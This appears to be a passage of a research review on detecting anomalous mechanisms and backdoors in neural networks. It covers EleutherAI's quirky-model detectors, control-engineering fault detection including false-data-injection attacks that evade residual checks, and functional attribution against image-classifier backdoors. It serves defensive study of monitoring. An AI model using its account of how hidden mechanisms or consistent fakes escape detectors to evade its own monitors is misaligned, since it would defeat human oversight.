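The 0.871 is the average, over nine tasks, of the detector's score with all layers combined. The paper's tables for individual tasks leave this combined score blank. Averaging the scores they do contain gives 0.757 for a typical layer and 0.836 for the layer marked as best, neither of which matches 0.816. Some of the underlying results also changed between the update and the paper. For example, the typical layer's score on the population task rose from 0.635 to 0.867. The most likely explanation is that the researchers reran the detector and handled the layers differently.

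The choice of layers can affect the score more than the choice between two detectors. In the first update, the score on the population dataset was 0.635 for a typical layer but 1.000 for all the layers together. So a difference of 0.03 between two detectors' averages in this work is not good evidence that one is better.

### When both rules give the same answer

Johnston and colleagues also scored the detectors separately on questions where the two rules agree and questions where they disagree. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 when the rules agree and 0.790 when they disagree. On Llama, it scored 0.750 and 0.712. A detector that responded only to wrong answers would score at chance when the rules agree, so these detectors must respond to something besides wrong answers. That could be the rule, but a detector that responded to the group of names would produce the same pattern.

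On SciQ, the detectors seem to have responded to the answer. The correct answer is "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. So when the rules disagree on a hard question, the correct answer is nearly always "false", while Bob's is "true", like the answers in the trusted set. A version of Mahalanobis distance restricted to the directions of greatest variance scored 0.195 on these questions in the first update, so it usually rated Bob's answers as more normal than Alice's. It scored 0.496 where the rules agree.

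This doesn't happen every time the balance of answers changes. Population has the same imbalance, with "true" for all the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, but the restricted version scored 0.978 on it.

### Measuring effects instead of activations

EleutherAI raised the possibility that a quirky model works out both answers on every prompt and chooses between them near the end. Most of its activations would then be the same for Alice and Bob, but the effects of those activations on the output would differ.

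Suppose one activation, $a$, represents the correct answer and another, $b$, represents Bob's. A third, $s$, is 1 for Alice-like names and 0 for Bob-like ones. If the output is

$$M = sa + (1-s)b,$$

then a question on which the rules agree could look like this.

| | Alice-like name | Bob-like name |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| Value of $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in output if $a$ is set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
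| Fall in output if $b$ is set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show which answer the model used. An activation-based detector could also find the difference in $s$, but in a real layer that difference might be a small change among thousands of activations.

Researchers measure such effects with activation patching. They replace one activation with another value, run the rest of the network again and record how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every replacement. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a faster approximation based on gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. If $h$ is the present value and $\bar{h}$ the replacement, the estimated effect is

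$$\Delta M \approx (\bar{h} - h)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}.$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for every activation, so there is no need to run the network again for each replacement.

Johnston and colleagues believe they were the first to use these estimates for anomaly detection. They took $M$ to be the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", and replaced the output of each attention head with its average. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens.) Both models have 32 heads per layer, so each layer gives 32 estimated effects on $M$ instead of 4,096 activations. The detector applies Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to these effects. A variant called probe shift also estimates how the same replacements affect a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

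On Mistral, the local outlier factor averaged 0.850 with effects and 0.846 with activations, but only the effects average includes the squaring task, where it scored 0.966. On the nine tasks included in both averages, it scored 0.837 with effects, slightly lower than with activations. On Llama, it scored 0.730 with effects and 0.762 with activations.

Effects did much better than activations on one Mistral task, NLI. The table uses Mahalanobis distance throughout and comes from EleutherAI's first update.

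| Mistral task | Activations | Effects | Both in one vector | Average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
| Average of nine tasks | 0.871 | 0.790 | 0.850 | 0.830 |

On Llama, effects worked better than activations on sentiment, where the local outlier factor scored 0.741 with probe shift and 0.488 with activations. On NLI it scored close to chance with either, but Llama had not learned Bob's rule for that task.

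Neither way of combining activations and effects beat activations alone on average. Putting both in one vector lost the advantage that effects had on NLI, perhaps because thousands of activations outweighed 32 effects. Averaging the two anomaly scores kept that advantage but did badly on sentiment, as effects did, perhaps because the scores based on effects varied more. Choosing the better of the two for each task would have given an average of 0.909, but that choice requires labelled anomalies.

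The detector may also have measured the wrong parts of the network. In a separate test, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the name was Alice-like or Bob-like, and replaced activations from the Alice-like prompt with those from the Bob-like one. On several tasks, a connection between the MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) in the last two layers appeared to play a large part in switching between the rules. Patching attention heads could not have revealed this connection. This test can't serve as a detector because it needs known examples of the anomaly.

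Errors in the estimates are another possible cause. The formula assumes that the output changes along a straight line as $h$ moves to $\bar{h}$, but in a real network it often follows a curve. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between parts of a network. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and were about twice as large.

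A detector can tolerate consistent errors because it compares the estimates for a new case with those for trusted cases. If every estimate were double the true value, the ranking would not change. Missing an important effect does more harm. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues found two kinds of failure that can make attribution patching miss components that matter. Two papers published after EleutherAI's experiments try to correct the estimates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) accounts for curvature, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors to adjust the rest.

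### Why do the detectors succeed and fail together?

Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, both on activations, had a correlation of 0.97, nearly as high as the 0.99 mentioned earlier for Mahalanobis distance and the count of new sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions.

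The correlations show that changing the scoring rule rarely made detection succeed on a task where activations had failed. They don't show whether the detectors miss the same cases, because they compare AUROCs rather than the scores of individual cases, and two detectors with the same AUROC could miss different ones. The large gap between arithmetic and the other tasks also raises the correlation between any two detectors that share it.

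The correlation between Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on effects was only 0.60. Effects did worse overall, but for several combinations of model, task and layer they did modestly better than chance where activations did not. The reverse was much less common, so effects seem to carry some separate information, even though the simple combinations did not benefit from it. Keenan and colleagues later looked for separate evidence in how the model's losses respond to changes in its weights.

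Success depended strongly on how far apart the average activations were in the two contexts. For each layer, the researchers calculated

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where the two $\mu$ are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, and $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the activations. In the paper, no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was the main exception.

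A simple calculation gives a similar pattern. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent units with equal variance, and the detector measures Mahalanobis distance from the average for Alice. Its AUROC would be about 0.63 at $S = 0.01$ and above 0.99 at $S = 0.1$. The results are therefore roughly what we would expect from a detector that responds to a shift in average activations, whatever its cause. In its second update, however, EleutherAI found a few layers of Mistral with high AUROCs despite low separation. This could happen if the two averages differ along a direction in which trusted activations hardly vary.

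Llama's activations separated less than Mistral's, which accounts for its lower scores but doesn't explain why the separation was smaller. Llama's answers on the tasks outside arithmetic were also less confident and less quirky, but across models, tasks and layers, the separation of the outputs explained only 9% of the variation in the separation of the activations. A large change in a model's answers therefore doesn't guarantee that these detectors will find it. A builder also can't calculate $S$ in advance, because it requires examples of the anomaly.

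### Adversarial images

EleutherAI also tried the detectors on adversarial images, which have small alterations designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. These anomalies don't come from a rule that the researchers trained into the model. On an ordinary image classifier, Mahalanobis distance on activations reached an AUROC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. On a classifier trained to resist these alterations, the same method did no better than chance.

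The performance of a detector based on estimated effects varied greatly from layer to layer on the ordinary classifier. On the resistant classifier, it did slightly better than chance fairly consistently across layers. This again suggests that effects carry some information that activation distance misses, but the advantage was too small to be useful. The researchers did not test whether an attacker could alter the images to fool both the classifier and the detectors.

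### Why EleutherAI set the work aside

The quirky tasks are simple by design, as each model has one faulty rule, and a name in the prompt triggers it. Real failures may involve many mechanisms and less obvious triggers, so Johnston and colleagues warn that performance could fall to chance outside these tasks. They think that the methods may be useful as weak detectors in low-stakes applications, where catching some anomalies is worthwhile, but that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and tests. Two models are also too few to show whether anomalies become harder to detect as models become more capable.

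Offline detectors did modestly better, but they too performed poorly on Llama outside arithmetic. EleutherAI judged its results not particularly promising and lowered the work's priority, but said it might return to it if it found a compelling and significantly new approach.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested similar detectors on more realistic failures in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. Combining a safety classifier with Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how improbable the text is raised the average share of failures caught from 39% to 45%. They chose failures unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the gain shows that detecting unfamiliar cases can help, whether or not the detectors respond to how the model produces its answer.

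## How do control engineers detect faults that ordinary readings hide?

EleutherAI's detectors responded mostly to a shift in average activations. Control engineers face a related problem in factories, aircraft and power grids, where a sensor can fail while its readings stay within their usual range. They use fault detection and isolation, which tests whether readings are consistent with each other rather than whether each one is common. Detection means noticing a fault, and isolation means working out which part has failed. Willsky compared several such methods in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975), and Gertler, Frank, Isermann and Ding later wrote standard surveys and textbooks.

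*Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) divides fault detection into two stages. The first is to calculate residuals, here the differences between the readings and what a model of the healthy system (the "plant") predicts. The second is to decide whether the residuals are large enough to indicate a fault.

### A tank with ordinary readings

Suppose a tank loses 10% of its water at every time step and gains whatever flows in. If $x_k$ is the level and $u_k$ the inflow, then

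$$x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + u_k + w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1. A working sensor gives an accurate reading, $y_k = x_k$, so the residual is

$$r_{k+1} = y_{k+1} - 0.9y_k - u_k.$$

| Case | Last reading | Inflow | Predicted | New reading | Residual, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor stuck at 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless new situation | 20 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
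| Leak hidden by a controller | 10 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 10 | −5 |

The tank often stands at 10 and has never reached 30 before, so a detector that scores readings by how common they are would accept the stuck sensor and flag the harmless case. Checking the residual instead would flag the stuck sensor and accept the harmless case.

In the third case, a controller adjusts the inflow to hold the level at 10, which normally takes an inflow of 1. When a leak drains an extra 0.5 per step, the controller raises the inflow to 1.5 and the level stays at 10. Each reading is ordinary on its own, but a level of 10 shouldn't need an inflow of 1.5. The survey *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* lists faults inside such control loops among the main reasons for using model-based methods.

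The residual corresponds to the conditional factor in the section on density models. The tank's equation gives a prediction even at 30, where there are no data. *Anomaly Detection at the European XFEL using a Parity Space based Method* (2022) gives this as a reason to monitor the cavities of an X-ray laser with a physical model, which needs no large training set and tolerates changes in operating conditions.

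### Parity relations

The tank's residual is an example of a parity relation, an equation that contains only known quantities and holds as long as nothing is broken. To derive such relations for a linear system, engineers stack several readings into one vector, $y = Ox + Tu$, where $x$ is the unknown state, $u$ the known inputs, and $O$ and $T$ come from the model. They then look for a matrix $P$ with $PO = 0$ and, as in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026), calculate

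$$r = P(y - Tu).$$

Because $PO = 0$, the unknown state drops out. For two successive tank readings, $O = (1, 0.9)^\top$ and $P = (-0.9, 1)$, which gives the residual above.

Chow distinguishes direct redundancy, where several sensors' readings at the same moment constrain each other, from temporal redundancy, which links readings at different times. Temporal redundancy lets engineers check one kind of sensor against another. For example, a vehicle's change in speed over a short interval $T$ should equal $T$ times its acceleration, so engineers can check a speed sensor and an accelerometer against each other.

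Some relations are more trustworthy than others. Acceleration is the rate of change of velocity in any flight. An aircraft's speed and acceleration are also related through aerodynamic forces, but engineers know that relation only from measurements, and it can be quite inaccurate. Chow and Willsky (1984), in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, therefore choose relations by minimising the worst effect that model errors could have on the residual.

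### Observers

An observer is a running simulation of the plant that corrects itself with each new reading. For the tank, it keeps an estimate $\hat{x}_k$ and updates it by

$$\hat{x}_{k+1} = 0.9\hat{x}_k + u_k + Lr_k, \qquad r_k = y_k - \hat{x}_k.$$

The gain, $L$, sets how strongly the sensor readings correct the observer's estimate. With $L = 0$, readings after the start have no effect, and the observer predicts from the inflow alone. With $L = 0.9$, its residual equals the parity residual. The table shows what happens, leaving out noise, when the sensor starts to read 1 too high.

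| Gain | Normal standard deviation of residual | When the fault starts | One step later | Two steps later | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A high gain makes the sensor fault stand out most clearly at first, but the observer's estimate soon follows the false readings. With no correction, the fault stays visible, but disturbances accumulate and make the residual noisier. At a gain of 0.9, a leak of 0.5 per step holds the residual at −0.5 for as long as the leak lasts, so how the residual changes over time helps to distinguish a leak from a bad sensor.

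The decision stage can recover some of the sensitivity lost in the residual by averaging over time. At a gain of 0.9, a lasting residual of 0.1 is only one standard deviation, but the average of 25 such residuals has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the same fault amounts to five standard deviations. Averaging delays detection by 25 steps.

With several sensors, the residual is a vector. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) scores it by $r^\top V^{-1} r$, where $V$ is the covariance that the model predicts for the residual. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, the same formula that AI researchers apply to activations, but the engineers apply it after subtracting the model's predictions from the sensor readings.

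### Which part has failed?

Suppose three sensors measure the same level, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, and read 9.0, 10.0 and 9.1. Each reading is ordinary on its own. The difference between two sensors normally has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Sensors 1 and 3 differ by 0.1, so they agree, but sensor 2 differs from them by 1.0 and 0.9, which is far too much.

| Faulty sensor | 1 minus 2 | 1 minus 3 | 2 minus 3 |
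|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small | Small | Small |
| Sensor 1 | **Large** | **Large** | Small |
| Sensor 2 | **Large** | Small | **Large** |
| Sensor 3 | Small | **Large** | **Large** |

The pattern points to sensor 2. Engineers call these structured residuals, because each one responds to some faults and not to others. Chow generalises the logic to any set of parity relations. If a relation still holds, engineers can rule out every part it involves, and the faulty part is the one common to all the broken relations. The parts can be of different kinds, such as sensors, pumps and valves.

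The direction of the residual vector contains more information than the pattern of large and small values. If the only two residuals are sensor 1 minus sensor 2 and sensor 2 minus sensor 3, an error of size $f$ shifts the pair by $(f, 0)$ when it is in sensor 1, by $(-f, f)$ when it is in sensor 2, and by $(0, -f)$ when it is in sensor 3. These directions differ, so two residuals are enough to identify one faulty sensor among three, whatever the size of the error.

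A detector that decides too early can identify the wrong part as faulty. Chow gives an example in which a sensor fault breaks one relation immediately and another a step later. After the first step, the pattern matches that of a failed actuator (a part that acts on the plant, such as a pump).

When engineers can list the likely faults, they can also run one filter for each. Each filter in Willsky's bank assumes a different condition of the plant, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of a condition when its filter predicts the readings well. If a fault is absent for a long time, its probability falls so close to zero that the method reacts very slowly when the fault occurs. Willsky therefore recommends setting a minimum probability, and found that values from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$ worked.

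### False readings that fit together

The three-sensor vote assumes that only one sensor fails. If sensors 1 and 3 both read 1 too high, the differences point to sensor 2, the only one that is right. If all three read 1 too high, every difference is normal.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that the same weakness affects the standard check on readings from power grids. In a simplified linear model of a grid, the readings are

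$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $x$ is the state of the grid, $H$ describes how each reading depends on it, and $e$ is noise. The operator finds the state $\hat{x}$ that fits the readings best and raises an alarm if $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$ exceeds a threshold. Now suppose that someone adds $Hc$ to the readings, for any vector $c$. The best-fitting state becomes $\hat{x} + c$, and the residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x},$$

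exactly as before. The false readings are the ones a different, healthy state would have produced. For the three level sensors, $H = (1, 1, 1)^\top$, so $Hc$ adds the same amount to each.

Parity relations have this blind spot because they cancel the unknown state. This keeps harmless changes of state from raising an alarm, but it also hides any faked readings that imitate such a change, even with a more sensitive threshold.

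Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, extend the point to nonlinear grids, where the physically possible readings form a curved surface and the residual measures a reading's distance from that surface. They attribute the limit to the surface itself, so it also applies to detectors that learn the surface from data, including autoencoders. PCA's reconstruction error, which missed the point (5, 5), is the same test with learned directions in place of the columns of $H$.

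### What restores detection?

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) compares monitors that check each moment separately with monitors that also use the plant's dynamics to check readings over time. A leak lowers all three level readings together, so comparing them with each other doesn't expose it, but the readings no longer satisfy the tank's equation. A sudden false rise of 1 in all three readings also violates the equation. False readings can escape detection only if they are consistent with the dynamics at every moment.

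Pasqualetti and colleagues built such a fake for a simulated water network, in which a thief takes water from a reservoir and alters the readings to hide the theft. This resembles the theft in the vault datasets, where every measurement still indicates that the diamond is there.

**Independent sensors.** *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that detecting fakes of the form $Hc$ requires only protecting a set of basic measurements, which are just enough readings to determine the whole state, and that this protection is necessary. An attacker who can't change these readings needs $H_pc = 0$, where $H_p$ contains their rows of $H$, and this is possible only if $c = 0$. For the tank, one protected level sensor is enough, but adding more sensors of the kind the attacker already controls is not.

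**Test signals.** An attacker may record normal readings and replay them later. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a defence called watermarking, which adds a small random signal to the controls and checks whether the plant responds. Suppose the tank's inflow is otherwise constant and the operator varies it randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2. Replayed readings reflect the old variations instead of the current ones, so the residual's standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The signal also disturbs the plant, so the paper's method designs the signal and the controller together.

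Watermarking catches replayed readings but not every falsified one. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that in a linear system, test signals give no extra protection against the most capable attacker. The effects of the signal and the attack add together, so an attacker can add a false change to the real readings without disturbing the response to the signal, or even knowing what the signal is.

Power companies can change the electrical properties of their lines so that fake readings based on the old properties no longer fit. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (2024) reviews this method. Similarly, if the tank's operator opened a valve so that 80% of the water remained after each step instead of 90%, fake readings based on the old equation would leave a residual of 1 at a level of 10.

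### From plants to neural networks

These methods were made for physical plants, so applying them to activations is an analogy. For example, when the circuit from the first section accepts a triple for the usual reason, $\max(a,b)$, $\max(b,c)$ and $b$ are all equal, so the differences between them can serve as parity relations.

| Triple | $\max(a,b) - b$ | $\max(b,c) - b$ | $\max(a,b) - \max(b,c)$ |
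|---|---|---|---|
| (700, 701, 700), usual reason | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5000, 7000, 6000), usual reason, new range | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (700, 699, 700), coincidence | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The test accepts the large numbers and flags the coincidence. Chow's logic can also be used to locate the change, because both broken relations involve $b$. Although nothing is wrong with $b$ itself, it is no longer the reason for the output.

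Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from this kind of fault detection mainly in where the relations come from. A leak changes the equation that governs a tank, but an anomalous input never changes a network's fixed layers. The detector therefore has to test relations that hold only while the network uses its usual mechanism. The error in predicting a later layer from an earlier one is meant to test such a relation. A person can find these relations in the circuit's proof, but the builder of a detector for a large network usually has to learn them from the trusted set.

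A plant's equation, like a learned relation, can fail outside the usual range. If the tank had an overflow pipe at 25, the equation would still predict 30, and a harmless reading of 25 would have a residual of −5. Engineers can inspect the tank for a pipe, but there is no comparable way to check how a learned relation between activations should behave outside the usual range.

Engineers usually have a list of possible faults too, which lets them design a residual for each and work out in advance which faults they would miss. Without a list, they can still use the plant's structure. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) starts from a table of which variables appear in which equations and uses it to find sets of equations with enough redundancy to compute a residual. A residual that moves away from zero then narrows down where the fault lies,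 even if nobody foresaw that fault. Building a similar table for a language model would require knowing which activations take part in which computation.

A researcher can test a neural network more freely than an operator can test a plant, because the operator has to keep test signals small and can rarely repeat a situation exactly. The researcher can run the network on the same input thousands of times, change any activation or weight, and measure how the output responds.

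## Can a detector compare computations instead of activations?

Because researchers can alter a network and rerun it, they can test whether the parts that produce its trusted outputs also produce a new one. Jenner sketched such a test for the vault, which doesn't require researchers to know what any of the parts do. Suppose a model first computes whether the diamond is safe, stolen, or stolen with a false picture on a screen hiding the theft, and then predicts the camera image. A search program looks for a subnetwork (a subset of the model's parts) that can reproduce the predictions on the trusted set. The detector then runs only this subnetwork on each new input. If the subnetwork's error is much larger than on trusted inputs, some other part of the model must have contributed to the prediction, and the detector flags the case.

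In the simple model of tampering, the reading is good if the diamond is there ($y = 1$) or the measurement is faked ($t = 1$). A subnetwork that only passes on $y$ is enough to predict the readings in the trusted set. On a fake, the full model predicts a good reading and the subnetwork predicts a bad one. This resembles the transcoder test described earlier, but the subnetwork is made of the model's own parts, so it can't learn a different way to imitate a step.

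The whole network also reproduces every trusted output, but a detector that used it would never flag anything, so the search has to find a small subnetwork. Even 100 parts have about $10^{30}$ subsets. A subnetwork that is too small will fail on harmless inputs that need a rarely used part. The method also works only if tampering uses parts outside the subnetwork. If the model predicts the images in a way that never involves the diamond, the subnetwork found on the trusted set will predict the fakes correctly too.

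### Which parts are mechanisms?

The search also needs a suitable list of parts. Single neurons and attention heads often do several unrelated jobs. Sharkey and colleagues point out that current feature dictionaries, such as those learned by sparse autoencoders, identify which features are active but not which mechanisms are, because the network's weights implement the mechanisms. Two inputs can activate the same "good reading" feature through different weights. They think mechanistic anomaly detection mainly needs better ways to divide a network into mechanisms, and may not need deep descriptions of what each one does.

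*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights as a sum of components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) removed the need to guess in advance how many components an input uses, and tested its method on toy models with known mechanisms.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They approximate each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents,

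$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training requires the output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant subcomponents are weakened or removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. Removing them all at once would be a weaker test, because two subcomponents that push the output in opposite directions could cancel out and both look unimportant.

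The model ended up using 9,972 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. A detector could record which subcomponents matter on the trusted set and flag a case that depends on any other. There appears to be no published test of this, and the decomposition may not be accurate enough yet. When researchers weakened or removed the unimportant subcomponents, the model did only as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training, depending on the method. Longer searches for damaging combinations also found some that changed its output drastically. The decomposition could easily get rare mechanisms wrong. The network that estimates importance could also make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones a detector has to judge.

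### When researchers already know the mechanism

For a few tasks, researchers know the algorithm a model usually uses and can test whether it still accounts for an answer. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) does this with Llama 3 8B. In one task, the model decides whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The researchers first locate the activations that hold an intermediate result of the algorithm. They then copy these activations from a new case into several verified cases and let the model finish. If its answers change as the algorithm predicts, the new case produced a usable intermediate result.

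Huang and colleagues used this test to predict whether the model's answer was correct. On familiar price questions, the test had an AUROC of 0.91, while a probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt had 0.96. When they changed the currency format, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.63 and the test's fell to 0.86. Across five tasks, the test was the best method in eight of ten unfamiliar settings.

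These results suggest that activations the model uses to reach its answer are a more stable basis for a detector than activations that merely correlate with success. But the test needs an algorithm somebody has already worked out, and it predicts whether the answer is correct, not whether the mechanism that produced it is normal.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs labelled errors but no known algorithm. The researchers replace parts of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and draw a graph of how the active features influence each other and the output. A classifier learns to recognise faulty reasoning steps from properties of the graph, such as its density and the number of active features in each layer. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on school maths problems, compared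 with 0.54 and 0.56 for probes trained on average activations. The graph properties that indicated errors differed greatly between tasks, and the researchers think the method requires too much computation for practical use.

### Changing the weights slightly

Keenan and colleagues detect anomalies without dividing the network into parts. Their method, functional attribution, uses the proxy from the first section, that the losses on two cases with a shared mechanism rise and fall together under small random changes to the weights. The detector flags a new case if its loss does not move with the losses on trusted cases.

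The method works as follows.

1. Split the trusted examples into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set, which serves for comparison.
2. Start from the trained weights, $w^*$, and take many small, partly random steps, giving a series of slightly different networks.
3. Run each of these networks on every reference case and every new case, and record the losses.
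4. Calculate the correlation between the new case's series of losses and that of each reference case.
5. Average the correlations, and treat a low average as a sign of an anomaly.

Each step changes the weights by

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{n\beta}{m}\nabla L_B(w_t) + \gamma(w_t - w^*)\right) + \sqrt{\epsilon}\,\eta_t.$$

The first term in the large brackets lowers the loss on a batch $B$ of $m$ examples from the $n$ in the sampling set. The second pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of these two terms, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The sampled networks stay close to the original and still do well on trusted data.

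A new case has no label, so step 3 measures its loss against the original network's answer. If a checkerboard patch makes a classifier classify a picture of a dog as an airplane, the detector measures how firmly each altered network still answers "airplane". The loss for "dog" would measure an answer that the original network did not give.

The method adapts influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that researchers usually use to estimate how much a training example affected a model's behaviour. The classical formula for the influence of an example $z$ on a quantity $\phi$ is

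$$-\nabla \phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z; w^*),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $H$, the Hessian, records how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction of weight space. For a large network, $H$ is enormous and usually has no inverse. Keenan and colleagues build on *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), which replaces the formula with the covariance between $\ell$ and $\phi$ over sampled weights. They then compare new cases with trusted examples instead of training examples, so the detector's builder doesn't need the training data.

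### Sharp and flat directions

If the weights change only slightly, each loss changes roughly in proportion to its gradient, and the covariance between the losses on two cases is approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\ell(z), \ell(z')] \approx \nabla \ell(z)^\top \Sigma\, \nabla \ell(z'), \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1}.$$

Here $H_T$ is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. The sampled weights barely move in sharp directions, where the curvature is high, because a small change there makes trusted predictions worse. They can move much further in flat directions without affecting trusted predictions.

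Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must depend mostly on flat directions, because using sharp ones would disturb normal predictions and ordinary testing would probably reveal the mechanism. Gradients on normal cases should lie along the sharp directions those cases share, and gradients on anomalous cases should lie along flat ones. The two sets of gradients then overlap little, so the losses on normal and anomalous cases are nearly uncorrelated.

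Suppose there are only two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 0, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The weights then have a variance of $1/101$ along the first direction and 1 along the second. Two clean cases have gradients $(10, 0.1)$ and $(10, -0.1)$, and an anomalous case has the gradient $(0.1, 3)$. The covariance of the clean pair is

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{101} + 0.1 \times (-0.1) \approx 0.98.$$

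Each clean loss has a variance of about 1, so their correlation is also about 0.98. The first clean case and the anomalous one have a covariance of

$$\frac{10 \times 0.1}{101} + 0.1 \times 3 \approx 0.31.$$

The anomalous loss has a standard deviation of 3, which lowers their correlation to about 0.10. Keenan and colleagues use correlation because anomalous losses often vary this much and can otherwise dominate the score.

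The clean pair correlates strongly only because its gradients are 100 times larger in the sharp direction than in the flat one. With gradients of $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, the correlation would fall to about zero, since the weights move ten times further in the flat direction. The method therefore works only if clean gradients are highly concentrated in sharp directions.

Keenan and colleagues checked this on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the full Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of clean gradients, while backdoor gradients needed 1,605 directions to reach 90%. Their condition for successful detection requires a value above 1, and this network's value was 1.15. The formula assumes a loss with a well-behaved minimum, which real networks don't have, so they offer the argument as intuition rather than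 proof.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. It covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets, with triggers in 5% of the training pictures. The measure was the Defense Effectiveness Rating,

$$\frac{(\text{fall in attack success}) - (\text{fall in clean accuracy}) + 1}{2},$$

which is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for a perfect one. A rejected picture counts as a failure for the attacker if it has a trigger and as an error if it is clean.

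The best online version of functional attribution had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best baseline, STRIP. STRIP blends each picture with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. When only 0.1% of the training pictures contained triggers, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59, so neither method was much use.

For every method that rejects individual images, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test itself. This treats those methods equally but overstates how well they would work in practice. All seven baselines were backdoor defences, and none was Mahalanobis distance or k-NN, so the results don't show that functional attribution beats a classical detector on image activations.

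A detector can also get a high rating without distinguishing real airplanes from triggered pictures. Every attack made the classifier give the same answer, which was "airplane" for the ten-class CIFAR-10. A detector that rejected every picture the classifier labelled "airplane" would stop the attack, lose only about a tenth of the clean pictures, and score about 0.95. The detectors were not given the attacker's chosen class, but a detector that identified it could score well without comparing mechanisms within the class. A more direct test would compare only pictures that received the same label. Keenan and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind in a two-dimensional map of one classifier's correlations, where clean and triggered pictures labelled "airplane" form separate groups.

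The version that scored 0.93 used the concordance coefficient, which falls when two series of losses have different averages or variances, even if they move together perfectly. Losses on triggered pictures tend to rise more when the weights change, perhaps because a backdoor is more fragile than ordinary features, so part of the score may reflect fragility. The version that used a plain average of correlations scored 0.89.

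### Backdoors in language models

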